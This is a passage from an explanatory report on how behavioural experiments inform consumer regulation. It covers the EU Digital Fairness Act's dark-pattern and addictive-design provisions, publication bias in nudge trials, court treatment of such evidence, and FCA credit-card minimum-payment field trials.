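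Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise seriously distort their economic behavior. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the EU's Digital Services Act already contains similar wording, but it applies only to online platforms and exempts practices covered by consumer law. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

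Article 10 also refers to a blacklist of ten designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) adds free trials that quietly turn into paid subscriptions. The Commission's experiment tested none of these four designs. Nagging and difficult cancellation were among the most common practices in the inspection of websites, and Luguri and Strahilevitz had tested obstacles to refusing, so the list fits the inspection and the American evidence better than it fits the Commission's experiment.

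A blacklist also changes when experiments are needed as evidence. Under a general prohibition, an authority has to argue case by case that a design is likely to mislead or manipulate people, and a company can respond with its own experiment. Once a design is on the list, the authority only has to show that the company used it. Experiments then matter mainly when the Commission decides what to put on the list. The Commission could extend the list by itself through delegated acts, which update the details of a law without passing a new one. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power and want it to cover offline practices too. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over how far the Commission can use it to create outright bans.

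The experiment's findings on personalization had less influence on the text. The emotional message had a somewhat larger effect with the matched picture, but the groups were too small to establish a difference of that size. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the impact assessment's preferred option included a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Article 12, which covers personalized advertising, omits that ban. It prohibits only advertising based on profiling people the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be minors, or based on sensitive data such as health.

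### The off switch for addictive features

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks (rewards for using a service on consecutive days) and certain interactions with AI. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and its companion, the EU KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. For adults, the main requirement is that companies let users turn such features off.

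The Commission's experiment can't support this article, because it measured a single choice between two packages and nobody could use either of them compulsively. Another part of the draft makes experiments on engagement more relevant by specifying that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the legal term for the consumer choices that unfair practices distort. Time spent on an app would count in the same way as a purchase, so a study in which autoplay kept people watching longer would bear directly on the legal question.

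The Commission considered requiring companies to switch the features off by default for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, the impact assessment lists concerns about business models and consumer experience among the reasons for rejecting this. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, gave a similar reason when journalists asked why the ban for children should not cover adults. She replied that many adults like such features, for example streaks for exercising or learning a language, and that the off switch would have to be very visible (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*).

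Neither reason depends on doubting that defaults work. Earlier experiments leave little room for doubt, and Bogliacino and colleagues describe another from Chile, where the consumer protection authority tested several cookie notices on its own website and concluded that a default favorable to the user worked best. The objection is that a default would also affect people who want the feature, since someone who values her language streak may never find the setting that restores it. The Commission's own experiment suggests a way to test this. Researchers could ask people how long they want to spend on an app, assign them to a version with the features on or off, and count how many spend far more or far less time than they intended. The evidence on off switches themselves appears later, with the other safeguards.

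Domínguez de Olazábal argues against the Commission's opt-out approach by citing its own consultation, in which 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to such features. This is weak evidence of what Europeans want, because respondents chose to take part and the percentage leaves out those who opposed any action. She also worries that the off switch will become a new cookie banner. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in the European Parliament, shares this worry. According to Stroebele Romero, van Sparrentak also pointed out that the technology companies had asked for exactly this approach.

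### The estimate of €13.7 billion

The impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer harm, including the value of lost time, or about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. The Fitness Check had estimated the financial harm from online problems at €7.9 billion or more a year. In its call for evidence on the new law, the European Commission said this was probably an underestimate because it left out lost time and non-financial damage such as mental harm.

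The new estimate of the harm the law would prevent is larger than the earlier estimate of the harm that exists. This is possible because the two figures count different things, and the treatment of time can easily account for a gap of this size. If the law saved each resident one hour a year and an official valued that hour at €13, the time saved would be worth nearly €6 billion. The choice of hourly value can therefore change the total by billions, even if no experiment has found a larger effect.

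An experiment like the Commission's could supply only one part of such an estimate. Analysts would also need to know how many people meet the practice in a year, how much a bad choice costs them and how many companies would comply. In the experiment, the researchers set the cost of a bad choice themselves through the payment scheme. Bogliacino and colleagues tried to convert their results into consumer losses in their working paper. An inconsistent choice cost participants 90% of their pay, so each percentage point of extra inconsistency meant an expected loss of 0.9%. They put the average consumer's loss from hidden information at 18.45%, but the published effect of 12 points implies about 11%. They seem to have treated effects measured in standard deviations as percentage points.

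### Two British cases

British regulators have used similar experiments under existing laws. Ofcom ran a trial on a mock video site with three versions of a settings screen, which preselected all content, nothing, or the reduced-sensitivity setting. Britain's Online Safety Act requires the largest platforms to give adults an early opportunity to say whether they want to keep the default setting or change it. Any of the three screens could arguably satisfy that wording, but the share of people who ended up with the protective setting was nearly three times as high when it was preselected as when all content was. Parliament did not specify what the screen should preselect, and the trial lets Ofcom measure how much depends on its guidance.

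In the FCA's 2024 trading-app experiment, some people invested on a basic mock platform and others on versions with added features. Push notifications increased the number of trades by about 11%, and a prize draw increased it by about 12%. As in the Ontario experiment, the harm has to be inferred from separate evidence about frequent traders.

The FCA acted before it had these results. In November 2022 it warned trading app operators about game-like features and told them to review their designs. The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, then required financial firms to aim for good outcomes for their retail customers. The FCA could write this rule without proving that prize draws harm people, but the experiment gave its supervisors a specific finding to raise with firms that use them. A firm can still reply that its customers and prize draw are different, and it will often have A/B tests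 to cite.

### What courts make of experiments

Under EU consumer law, courts consider whether a practice would affect the average consumer, whom the Court of Justice defines as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. According to the preamble of the 2005 directive, the average consumer test "is not a statistical test", and national courts must use their own judgement. In *Gut Springenheide*, a 1998 case about egg labelling, the Court of Justice allowed a national court to order a survey or an expert report when it had particular difficulty deciding whether a statement was misleading. An experiment can therefore inform a judge's decision, but no particular percentage of misled participants determines the outcome.

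The definition seems to leave little room for psychology, since a circumspect person reads the terms behind the three dots. In *Compass Banca*, a case about a lender that offered customers unrelated insurance together with their loans, an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer is perfectly rational. In November 2024 the Court kept its definition but added that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions. It also held that selling the two products together is not automatically aggressive or unfair. An authority that cites a bias therefore still has to show that the practice, in the circumstances of the case, is likely to distort the behavior of a reasonably careful person.

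The Commission's experiment suits this standard. It paid half of its participants to think carefully, and hidden information misled that half by about 12 extra points, so a lawyer can't dismiss the result by saying that they were careless. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, asked the EU to update the definition. The proposal makes a smaller change, to the definition of vulnerability. Sibony and colleagues read it as recognizing that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes a limiting condition, that the circumstance must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Someone who is only tired or in a hurry, like the other half of the experiment's participants, would probably not qualify.

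American courts have struck down rules because agencies had measured the wrong outcome. In 2011 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required graphic warnings on the top half of cigarette packs. It had tested candidate images on about 18,000 people, recording their emotional reactions, what they remembered and whether they intended to quit. In *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (2012), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the requirement violated the companies' freedom of speech. The majority found no real evidence that the warnings would achieve the government's stated aim of reducing smoking. The FDA's own analysis had estimated that they would lower the smoking rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which was not statistically different from zero.

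The FDA later designed new warnings, this time to improve the public's understanding of the risks of smoking, and ran new experiments to measure whether people learned something from the images. A different appeals court accepted these warnings under the First Amendment in 2024. The two courts applied different legal tests, because the Washington court had relaxed its own approach to factual disclosures in 2014. But the FDA's position had also become easier to defend, since an online experiment can show that people have learned something but can rarely show that they will stop smoking.

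A court may also strike down a rule without considering good evidence for it. In October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a "click to cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck it down days before companies had to comply. The agency had omitted a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives, which is required for any rule with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. It had first estimated a smaller effect, but its own administrative law judge disagreed. The court did not decide whether easier cancellation would help consumers. The outcome depended on the agency's early estimate of the rule's economic effect, which behavioral experiments do not provide.

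### Whether the decision comes first

Critics of evidence-based policy suspect that governments choose a rule and then look for experiments to justify it. The European case gives them some support. The European Parliament called for legislation against addictive design in December 2023. The Commission's memorandum traces the mandate for the Digital Fairness Act to a letter of 17 September 2024, in which the Commission's president instructed the incoming consumer commissioner to tackle dark patterns, addictive design and online profiling. The Commission published the Fitness Check about two weeks later. Officials had surely read drafts of it before the letter, so it may still have influenced the decision. But the dates suggest that the EU had decided to act on these subjects before the public could examine the evidence, and that the evidence, if it mattered at all, mattered more to the choice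 of remedies than to the decision to act.

The Commission's choice of remedies is only partly consistent with the experimental evidence. The experiment's clearest result for a legislator was that asking people to confirm their choice did not undo the effect of a dark pattern. A ban on the worst designs fits that result because it requires no extra work from consumers. But the Commission would have had other reasons to prefer a ban, including years of difficulty proving case by case that a design is unfair. For addictive features, it chose a remedy that leaves the work to the user.

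The best reply to the critics is that null results have sometimes changed what a regulator did. The FCA tested several changes to insurance renewal notices in trials with more than 300,000 customers. Printing last year's premium next to the new one led 11% to 18% more home insurance customers to switch or negotiate, while simpler notices, leaflets and reminders had little or no effect. From April 2017 the FCA required insurers to show last year's premium and a line encouraging people to shop around. It did not require the leaflets or reminders. If the trials had been only for show, the FCA could have required every change it tested and looked more active. The credit-card trials also gave the FCA a reason not to adopt a remedy that had looked promising, because customers changed their automatic payments but did not reduce their debts.

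Overdraft rules show how much the timing of evidence matters. The FCA study of bank records, published in 2015, found no benefit from annual account summaries, but it found that customers who signed up for both text alerts and a mobile banking app paid 24% less in unarranged overdraft charges. These comparisons were not randomized, but they pointed regulators towards alerts, and from 2018 the CMA required banks to enroll customers automatically in alerts about unarranged overdrafts. British banks also had to start sending customers a yearly statement of fees in 2018, because an EU directive had imposed that requirement in 2014, before the FCA published its findings.

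## Why published effects are larger than effects at scale

Officials writing an impact assessment must estimate how much a rule will change behavior. They often take the estimate from published experiments, which tends to make it too large. The best evidence of this comes from trials of nudges, which are small changes in how an organization presents a choice, such as a clearer letter or a reminder, that leave prices and options unchanged.

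### Two government units and the journals

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares 126 trials run by two American units, on 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the results of every trial run between 2015 and mid-2019 by the Office of Evaluation Sciences and by the Behavioural Insights Team's North American office, which worked mainly with cities. They kept only trials with a comparison group and a yes-or-no outcome, and excluded those that used payments or changed a default.

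| | Journal trials | Unit trials |
|---|---|---|
| People in a typical treatment group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average take-up without the nudge | 26% | 17% |
| Average effect of a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Nudges that significantly backfired | 0 of 74 | 13 of 241 |

An average effect of 1.4 points can still be worthwhile for a government that is sending the letter anyway, because improving the letter costs almost nothing. The average also understates what behavioral science can do, because the units could rarely change a default. In the one trial where they did, on 1.3 million people, the two versions raised take-up by 9.4 and 11.2 points.

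None of the units' nudges concerned consumer behavior, and only three of the nudges in the journals did. A typical unit trial reminded soldiers to re-enroll in a savings plan or urged homeowners to make repairs. The comparison shows how far published effects can exceed effects at scale, but it can't establish the size of that gap for a consumer rule.

### How a small trial exaggerates

Publication bias is the tendency for striking or statistically significant results to be published more often than null ones. Its effect is worst when trials are small. Suppose that 17.5% of customers shop around for insurance, and that a new reminder would raise this to 18.9%, a true effect of 1.4 points. A research team tests the reminder with 500 people in each group. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically pushes an estimate from the truth, is:

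√[(0.175 × 0.825 + 0.189 × 0.811) / 500] ≈ 0.024, or about 2.4 points

An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 4.8 points here. That is more than three times the true effect, so the team can get a significant positive result only by overestimating the effect.

If 1,000 teams ran this trial, about 83 would find a significant increase, six would find a significant decrease, and 911 would find no significant change. The trial's power is therefore about 9%. The 83 significant increases would average about 5.9 points, four times the true effect, even if no team cheated. If journals published all the significant results and one in ten of the others, the published average would be about 3.1 points, more than double the true effect.

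| People per group | Power | Average significant increase | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9% | 5.9 points | 4.2 times |
| 2,000 | 21% | 3.1 points | 2.2 times |
| 5,000 | 44% | 2.1 points | 1.5 times |
| 12,000 | 80% | 1.6 points | 1.1 times |

Detecting this effect reliably takes about 12,000 people per group, according to the sample size formula given earlier. Few online experiments for regulators are close to that size.

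### How DellaVigna and Linos separated the causes

The journals' trials differed from the nudge units' trials in more than size. For example, they more often involved in-person contact, which may work better than an email. DellaVigna and Linos therefore had to work out how much of the gap in effects came from selective publication and how much from differences between the nudges.

If selective publication inflates results, smaller published trials should report larger effects. The 2020 working paper version of *RCTs to Scale* found this pattern in the journal trials, where the reported effect rose by about one percentage point for each additional percentage point in the smallest effect a trial could detect. The nudge units' trials showed no clear relationship. Extrapolating both patterns to a trial with no noise left no detectable difference between the journal and nudge unit effects.

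Selection should also leave few results just below the threshold for significance. Nine of the journal papers had a strongest result less than one standard error above the threshold, and only two had one less than one standard error below it. The units' results showed no such drop below the threshold.

DellaVigna and Linos then built these ideas into a statistical model with three assumptions. True effects vary from trial to trial, with many near zero and a few that are large. Chance adds an error to each trial's measured effect, and the size of that error depends on the sample. A paper with no significant result is less likely to be published than a paper with at least one. The researchers fitted the model to the published results and estimated that papers without a significant result were only about a tenth as likely to be published as papers with one.

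The *Supplement to "RCTs to Scale"* (2022) includes a version of the model that is fitted to both sets of trials together. In this version, the journals' average effect is 6.7 points before allowing for selection and about 3.1 points after. If the journals had also tested the same mix of nudges as the units, their average would have been about 1.5 points, almost the same as the model's estimate of 1.6 points for the units. Allowing for selection thus closes roughly 70% of the gap, the same share that DellaVigna and Linos attribute in the published article to selective publication, made worse by low power.

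The 70% estimate is less certain than it looks because it rests on 26 papers. In the 2020 version, selection could explain the whole gap, and the type of nudge alone could explain two thirds of it. The two explanations overlap because trials of in-person nudges tend to be small and to report large effects. In-person nudges made up 28% of the nudges in the journals and averaged 14.8 points. Letters averaged only 1.7 points in the journals, compared with 2.4 points in the units, although the journal figure comes from four trials.

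### What forecasters expected

Before publishing, DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 people, mostly academics and people working in government, non-profits or companies, to predict the results. The median forecast for the units' trials was 4 points, nearly three times the actual figure. Researchers who had never run a field experiment expected 5 points. Nudge unit staff expected 1.95, but they did worse on the journals' average, guessing 3.3 points when it was 8.7. Each group seems to have assumed that other trials resembled the ones it knew.

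Forecasts determine the size of trials. A regulator that expected a 4-point rise from a baseline of 17.5% would recruit about 1,500 people per group. If the true effect were 1.4 points, the trial would have about a 17% chance of detecting it, and a statistically significant result would greatly overestimate it.

### The dispute over the average nudge

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others into one estimate, and it covers several fields. According to the blog Data Colada, it combined 447 effects and reported an average of d = 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For a yes-or-no outcome with a baseline of 17.5%, 0.43 would mean a rise of about 16 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues found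 moderate publication bias but kept the uncorrected average as their headline result.

Three letters in the same journal disputed the result. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that runs many models of publication bias and gives the most weight to those that predict the data best. This reduced the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used a different correction and got an average of almost exactly zero, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

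The figures in Maier and colleagues' paper are less definite than its title, which suggests that nudges do nothing. Overall, the data fitted a small average effect about as well as no effect. When the researchers used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11, and the data favored an effect by about three to one. Even the overall average of 0.04 corresponds to about 1.5 percentage points at a baseline of 17.5%. That is almost exactly the effect the government units found, which DellaVigna and Linos called "sizable".

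The breakdown by type is more useful to a regulator than the overall average:

| Type of nudge | Average d before correction | After correction | Evidence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as labels and feedback | 0.25 | 0.00 | Strong, against an average effect |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | Moderate, against an average effect |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | Undecided |

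Disclosure rules belong in the first row. Nudges in finance, the domain closest to much consumer regulation, also had an average effect of zero after correction.

Data Colada objected in "Meaningless Means" that the 447 effects came from studies too different for their average to describe any of them. In their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues agreed that the differences between studies are important. In their letter, they had found signs of real differences in every type and domain except finance, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does nothing.

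Data Colada is right that no average can tell a regulator whether a specific default will work, and a good trial of that default should count for much more. But a regulator often has only one small, noisy trial, and the average effect of similar measures can help it judge whether a surprisingly large result is believable.

The corrections have their own weakness, as a study of climate behavior shows. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 estimates of attempts to get people to save energy, recycle or drive less without paying them. The average effect was 0.335 in studies with fewer than 100 people per group and 0.028, one twelfth as much, in studies with more than 500. After correction, the overall average was zero.

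This result depends almost entirely on a model that extends the trend between study size and effect size to a hypothetical study with no noise. When the researchers used only models of which results get published, the average effect was 0.064 and the evidence was inconclusive. Small studies can also have larger effects without any bias, because a team may be able to visit 80 households but not 8,000. The published results alone don't show how much of the trend comes from such differences in delivery and how much from bias.

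Bartoš and Maier (2024), in *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta‐analyses in medicine*, surveyed more than 68,000 meta-analyses and found that publication bias was most severe in economics, closely followed by environmental sciences and psychology, and least severe in medicine. Regulators' behavioral teams draw mostly on economics and psychology.

### Moving a choice instead of changing it

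Effects can also shrink at scale even when the original trial was accurate. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) includes two large trials of text messages encouraging patients of UCLA Health, a Californian hospital network, to get a COVID-19 vaccine. In one trial, reminders raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by 2.8 percentage points within four weeks. The effect fell to 1.0 point when the researchers counted vaccinations anywhere in California, and after eight weeks it was 0.05 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the people the reminders prompted would have got vaccinated anyway, later or elsewhere.

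Consumers can also offset a remedy's effect through their other choices, as the FCA found with credit card payments. A warning that stops someone from buying insurance in one shop may lead her to buy it later or in another shop, and an experiment with a single mock shop would count that purchase as prevented.

Saccardo and colleagues also found that nudges had smaller effects where few people were already inclined to act. The vaccine reminders, for example, had less effect on patients who had skipped recent flu shots. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, similarly reports that a nudge's effect depends on whether people already wanted the option it favors. A regulator's prompts may therefore mainly help customers who were already fairly careful, which is a problem if the rule is meant for less careful ones.

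In the 123 trials, academics reported effects 5.7 points larger on average than government agencies did. Saccardo and colleagues argue that differences in people's motivation and in the breadth of the outcome help explain this gap, even after allowing for publication bias. Their analysis of these trials shows only correlations, but the vaccine trials provide randomized evidence for their explanation.

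### Whether harm is exaggerated too

The evidence so far concerns remedies, but the same arithmetic applies to experiments on harm. If a manipulative design has a true effect of 1.4 points and researchers test it on 500 people per group, the statistically significant results will again average four times the true effect.

Selection for significance exaggerates effects very little when they are large compared with the noise, so not every published harm is inflated. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, aggressive dark patterns raised sign-ups by about 31 points. If the researchers split their participants evenly, that is about 13 standard errors from zero. Almost any sample would have produced a significant result, so selection could hardly have inflated the effect. The same is true of the gap between the persuasive chatbot and the search page in the bookshop experiment. Smaller effects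 deserve more suspicion. In the European Commission's experiment, for example, an emotional message added roughly 4 points among hurried participants. The researchers there reported every practice they tested, along with a remedy that failed, which limits the risk of exaggeration.

Publication bias could exaggerate or understate the harm AI products do. Journals and news outlets may prefer alarming findings about AI, which would make it harder to publish a study showing that a chatbot did no measurable harm. A company that finds harm in its own A/B tests has little reason to tell anyone. Both biases are plausible, but the comparison of nudge trials can't confirm either. They wouldn't cancel out, because they affect different product designs. Academic studies might exaggerate the harm of designs that outsiders can imitate, while the worst features of a live product might never appear in the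 literature.

There is firmer evidence that published trials leave out remedies that backfire. If the nudges in journals had backfired as often as those in the units, about four of the 74 would have done so to a statistically significant degree, but none did. Chance alone could have produced some of the units' 13 backfires, perhaps six if no nudge had any real effect. Even so, a regulator that reads only journals would not learn that a well-meant letter can make things worse.

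Small trials also miss real harm. In the example of 500 people per group, about nine trials in ten would not detect the effect, and a company could truthfully report that its design had "no significant effect". On a service with 10 million users, a 1.4 percentage point effect would affect 140,000 people.

### What a fourfold error does to an impact assessment

Suppose a rule requires shops to show a warning before 10 million purchases a year. Each bad purchase the warning prevents saves the customer £40, and the rule costs firms £12 million a year.

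| | Using the published effect | Using the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in bad purchases | 5.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Purchases prevented | 590,000 | 140,000 |
| Savings to consumers | £23.6 million | £5.6 million |
| Cost to firms | £12 million | £12 million |
| Net benefit | £11.6 million gain | £6.4 million loss |

The rule breaks even at 3 points, so the exaggerated estimate reverses the decision. The exaggeration would not matter if the rule cost £3 million, because the benefits would exceed the costs under either the exaggerated or the true effect, or if it cost £30 million, because they would under neither. This is a good reason to work out the break-even effect before a trial, as the FCA prefers to do.

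Errors can also multiply. An assessment may use one study to estimate the size of a harm and another to estimate the share of it that a remedy removes. If both estimates are twice the true value, the estimated benefit is four times the true benefit.

Exaggerated effects also favor weak remedies over strong ones. If a label seems to work four times as well as it does, a ban or a protective default looks unnecessary. DellaVigna and Linos cite a survey of policymakers by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), which found that too much optimism about nudges reduces support for taxes.

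### Corrections

Preregistration would have limited the bias in the journals, but DellaVigna and Linos could find no preregistered plan for any of the 26 trials published there. A public registry also lets reviewers look for trials with unreported results, but only if researchers register on time. Of the 3,379 trials in the American Economic Association's registry in March 2020, researchers had registered 1,315 before the intervention began.

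Publishing every trial directly addresses selective publication. The two American units kept a report on each trial regardless of its result, and the Office of Evaluation Sciences posts all of its results online. DellaVigna and Linos needed those records for their comparison because 87% of the units' trials had never appeared in a working paper or journal.

Large samples reduce the exaggeration that selective publication causes. Researchers wrote up 16 of the units' trials as academic papers, and significant results were over-represented among them about as strongly as in the journals. Yet the average effect in those papers was 0.97 points, slightly below the average for all the units' trials, because estimates from large samples vary less around the true effect. A regulator with a fixed budget could therefore test two versions of a warning on large groups instead of eight versions on small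 ones.

Replication helps because the second trial, unlike the first, was not selected for its result. But it has to be much larger than the original. A repeat of the 500-person trial would fail to detect the true effect nine times in ten, and critics would wrongly conclude that the remedy had failed. Averaging the two results would not remove the bias, because the first is still exaggerated.

When a second trial is impossible, a regulator can shrink its estimate towards the average for similar trials:

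adjusted effect = average + w × (observed effect − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the trial, and τ measures how much true effects vary between trials. A noisy trial gets a small w, so the adjustment pulls its result strongly towards the average. For example, the typical lucky result is 5.9 points with a standard error of 2.4, where the average is 1.4. The supplement reports several estimates of τ for the units' trials, including 3.5 points and 0.6 points. The adjusted effect is 4.4 points if τ is 3.5 (w is about 0.67), but 1.7 points if τ is 0.6 (w is about 0.06).

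In the warning example, where the rule breaks even at 3 points, whether the rule passes would depend on the choice of τ. The dispute between Data Colada and Maier and colleagues matters here because τ measures how much the real effects differ, which an average does not show. To estimate τ for consumer remedies, regulators would need a complete record of their own trials, including the failures.

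## Whether results from online tests hold in real markets

A large, honest and fully published online experiment can still mislead a regulator, because people may behave differently outside a mock website. The best-documented case is the FCA's research on credit card repayments. Its researchers tested one remedy online and a closely related one on real customers, whose debts they followed for months. In 2025, one of the researchers also reported a field test of the original remedy.

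### The online tests

The minimum payment on a British credit card bill typically covers interest, fees and 1% of the balance, with a floor of £5, so it falls as the debt does. A customer who owes £1,000 at 18.9% interest and pays only the minimum needs about 18 and a half years to clear the debt, while one who pays a fixed £25 a month needs just over five years. About one in four British card payments are at or near the minimum. Psychologists had suggested that the minimum acts as an anchor, a number that pulls people's choices toward it even when it is irrelevant. If so, hiding the minimum should make people pay more.

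The FCA tested removing the minimum payment in two online experiments. In the first, about 700 people looked at a mock repayment screen and decided how much of an imaginary bill to pay, given their finances at the time. Removing the minimum raised payments by nearly 20% (Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2018, *Helping credit card users repay their debt*).

The second experiment, reported in *Weighing Anchor On Credit Card Debt* (Guttman-Kenney, Leary and colleagues, 2021), showed real cardholders a copy of their lender's own payment screen. The analysis covered 3,044 people who did not pay automatically, each shown an imaginary bill of £532.60 or £3,217.36. Hiding the minimum payment raised the average payment by 11.3 percentage points of the bill, a relative increase of 44%. The share who paid exactly the minimum fell by 27 points to almost zero, and the share who paid in full rose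 by 7.1 points. Anyone who typed less than the minimum saw a prompt that stated it and could then change the amount.

The researchers also compared the survey answers with the same people's real payments. People who chose the minimum in the survey tended to pay it in real life, and the correlation between hypothetical and real payments was 0.4. Adams and colleagues wrote that this made them even more confident that hypothetical choices would carry over. But the comparison covered only people who had seen the ordinary screen, both in the survey and on their real accounts. Their survey answers could roughly predict who pays a lot and who pays a little, but not what they would do if the minimum disappeared from a real payment screen, because none of them had faced that.

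### The trials with lenders

The FCA asked card companies to test hiding the minimum payment on their real payment screens, but none could do so in the time available. Some agreed to test other measures. In a trial on nearly 30,000 customers, one lender added a box to some monthly statements with a graph showing how long the debt would last if the customer paid only the minimum. A focus group had called the graph "shocking", but it had no effect on what customers paid. Lenders also sent similar information to customers whose direct debits (automatic payments from a bank account) covered only the minimum. One or two cards in every hundred moved off the minimum, but the effect faded with time and debt did not change.

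The most ambitious trial, which Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers*, covered 40,708 new credit cards from a large lender. It compared two versions of the screen on which new customers set up a direct debit. The usual version offers to pay the full balance, a fixed amount or the minimum, and the other lacked the minimum option. Customers could still set up a minimum direct debit by phoning the lender.

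| Outcome | Normal screen | Change with the minimum option hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Direct debit set to the minimum, second statement | 36.9% | −27.3 points |
| Paid only the minimum, seventh statement | 30.1% | −7.1 points |
| Had any direct debit, seventh statement | 78.1% | −4.4 points |
| Missed a payment, seventh statement | 3.7% | +0.4 points |
| Debt left on the card, seventh statement | £1,963 | +£4 (95% interval −£30 to +£38) |

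By the seventh statement, about six months after a customer opened the card, the new screen had made a large and lasting difference to direct debits. But the researchers detected no effect on debt, spending or borrowing costs, either on this card or across all the customer's cards.

### Why the debts stayed the same

The new pattern of direct debits should have cut average debt by about 4.5%, or £88, if nothing else had changed. The interval in the table rules out a fall of that size. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues found three responses that offset the expected reduction.

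Many customers set a fixed amount only slightly above the minimum, and the minimum rose to that amount as they spent more on the card. By the seventh statement, a third of the fixed direct debits in the new-screen group no longer exceeded the minimum. Other customers set up no direct debit at all, and some of them then forgot to pay. The rest paid more automatically and less by hand. Over seven statements, customers with the new screen paid about £27 more by direct debit and £19 less by hand. Their total payments were £7 higher on an average of £1,277, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

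The main reason seems to be that many of these customers had no spare money, and a different screen can change how people arrange their payments but not how much money they have. Of the 3,753 customers whose bank balances the researchers could see, only 13% had nothing in their accounts on a single day before they opened the card. But half had fallen to about zero at some point in the previous 90 days.

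Other credit card remedies have had offsetting effects. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues cite a trial by Medina (2021) in which reminders helped cardholders avoid late fees but led them to pay more in overdraft fees. To improve welfare, a remedy has to change the targeted choice, people's other adjustments must not undo that change, and the original choice has to have been a mistake. Someone who pays the minimum because she needs the rest of her money for rent is not making a mistake, and a remedy that got her to pay more would not help her.

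### The online remedy on real bills

None of this disproved the original online result, because setting up a direct debit is a one-off decision and the online tests concerned manual payments. The FCA announced plans to consult on a rule requiring lenders to hide the minimum payment. It later put the plan on hold, partly because of the pandemic and partly to wait for an evaluation of its other credit card rules.

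*Targeting Higher Credit Card Payments* (Guttman-Kenney, 2025) tested the idea on real payments, with 6,714 customers of an American lender. The lender's app normally showed the minimum payment as one of the options. One treatment group saw the screen without that option, and a second saw neither the minimum nor an option to pay half the bill. As in the online survey, anyone who entered less than the minimum saw a prompt stating the minimum.

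After six statements, the estimated effect of hiding the minimum on payments was −1.3 percentage points of the bill, with a standard error of 1.2. That is compatible with anything from a fall of nearly four points to a rise of about one. The comparable online estimate was a rise of 11 or 12 points. The estimate for the second group was −0.5 points, also indistinguishable from zero.

The app's click records show that many customers first typed an amount below the minimum, saw the prompt, and then changed their payment to the minimum or slightly more. Fewer people paid exactly the minimum, but many of those who stopped doing so paid less than a dollar above it. Guttman-Kenney concludes that the minimum is a target that people short of cash try to reach, and that showing it may raise some payments. If he is right, the rule the FCA was considering would have been based on the wrong explanation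 of why people pay so little.

### Where the differences come from

Six features of a test can make its result differ from a rule's effect, and the credit card research includes examples of nearly all six.

Online and field results may differ because the participants differ. In the online survey, according to the abstract of *Weighing Anchor on Credit Card Debt* (2023), hiding the minimum payment mainly increased payments by people in less financial distress. The American app users had low credit scores and an average credit limit of about $290, so a smaller effect was likely among them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Guttman-Kenney also found no effect among customers who still had room to borrow. The choice of firm matters too. In field trials of the same new direct debit screen, fixed direct debits rose by 21 points at one British lender and 40 at a second, so even a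 good field result may not transfer to another firm.

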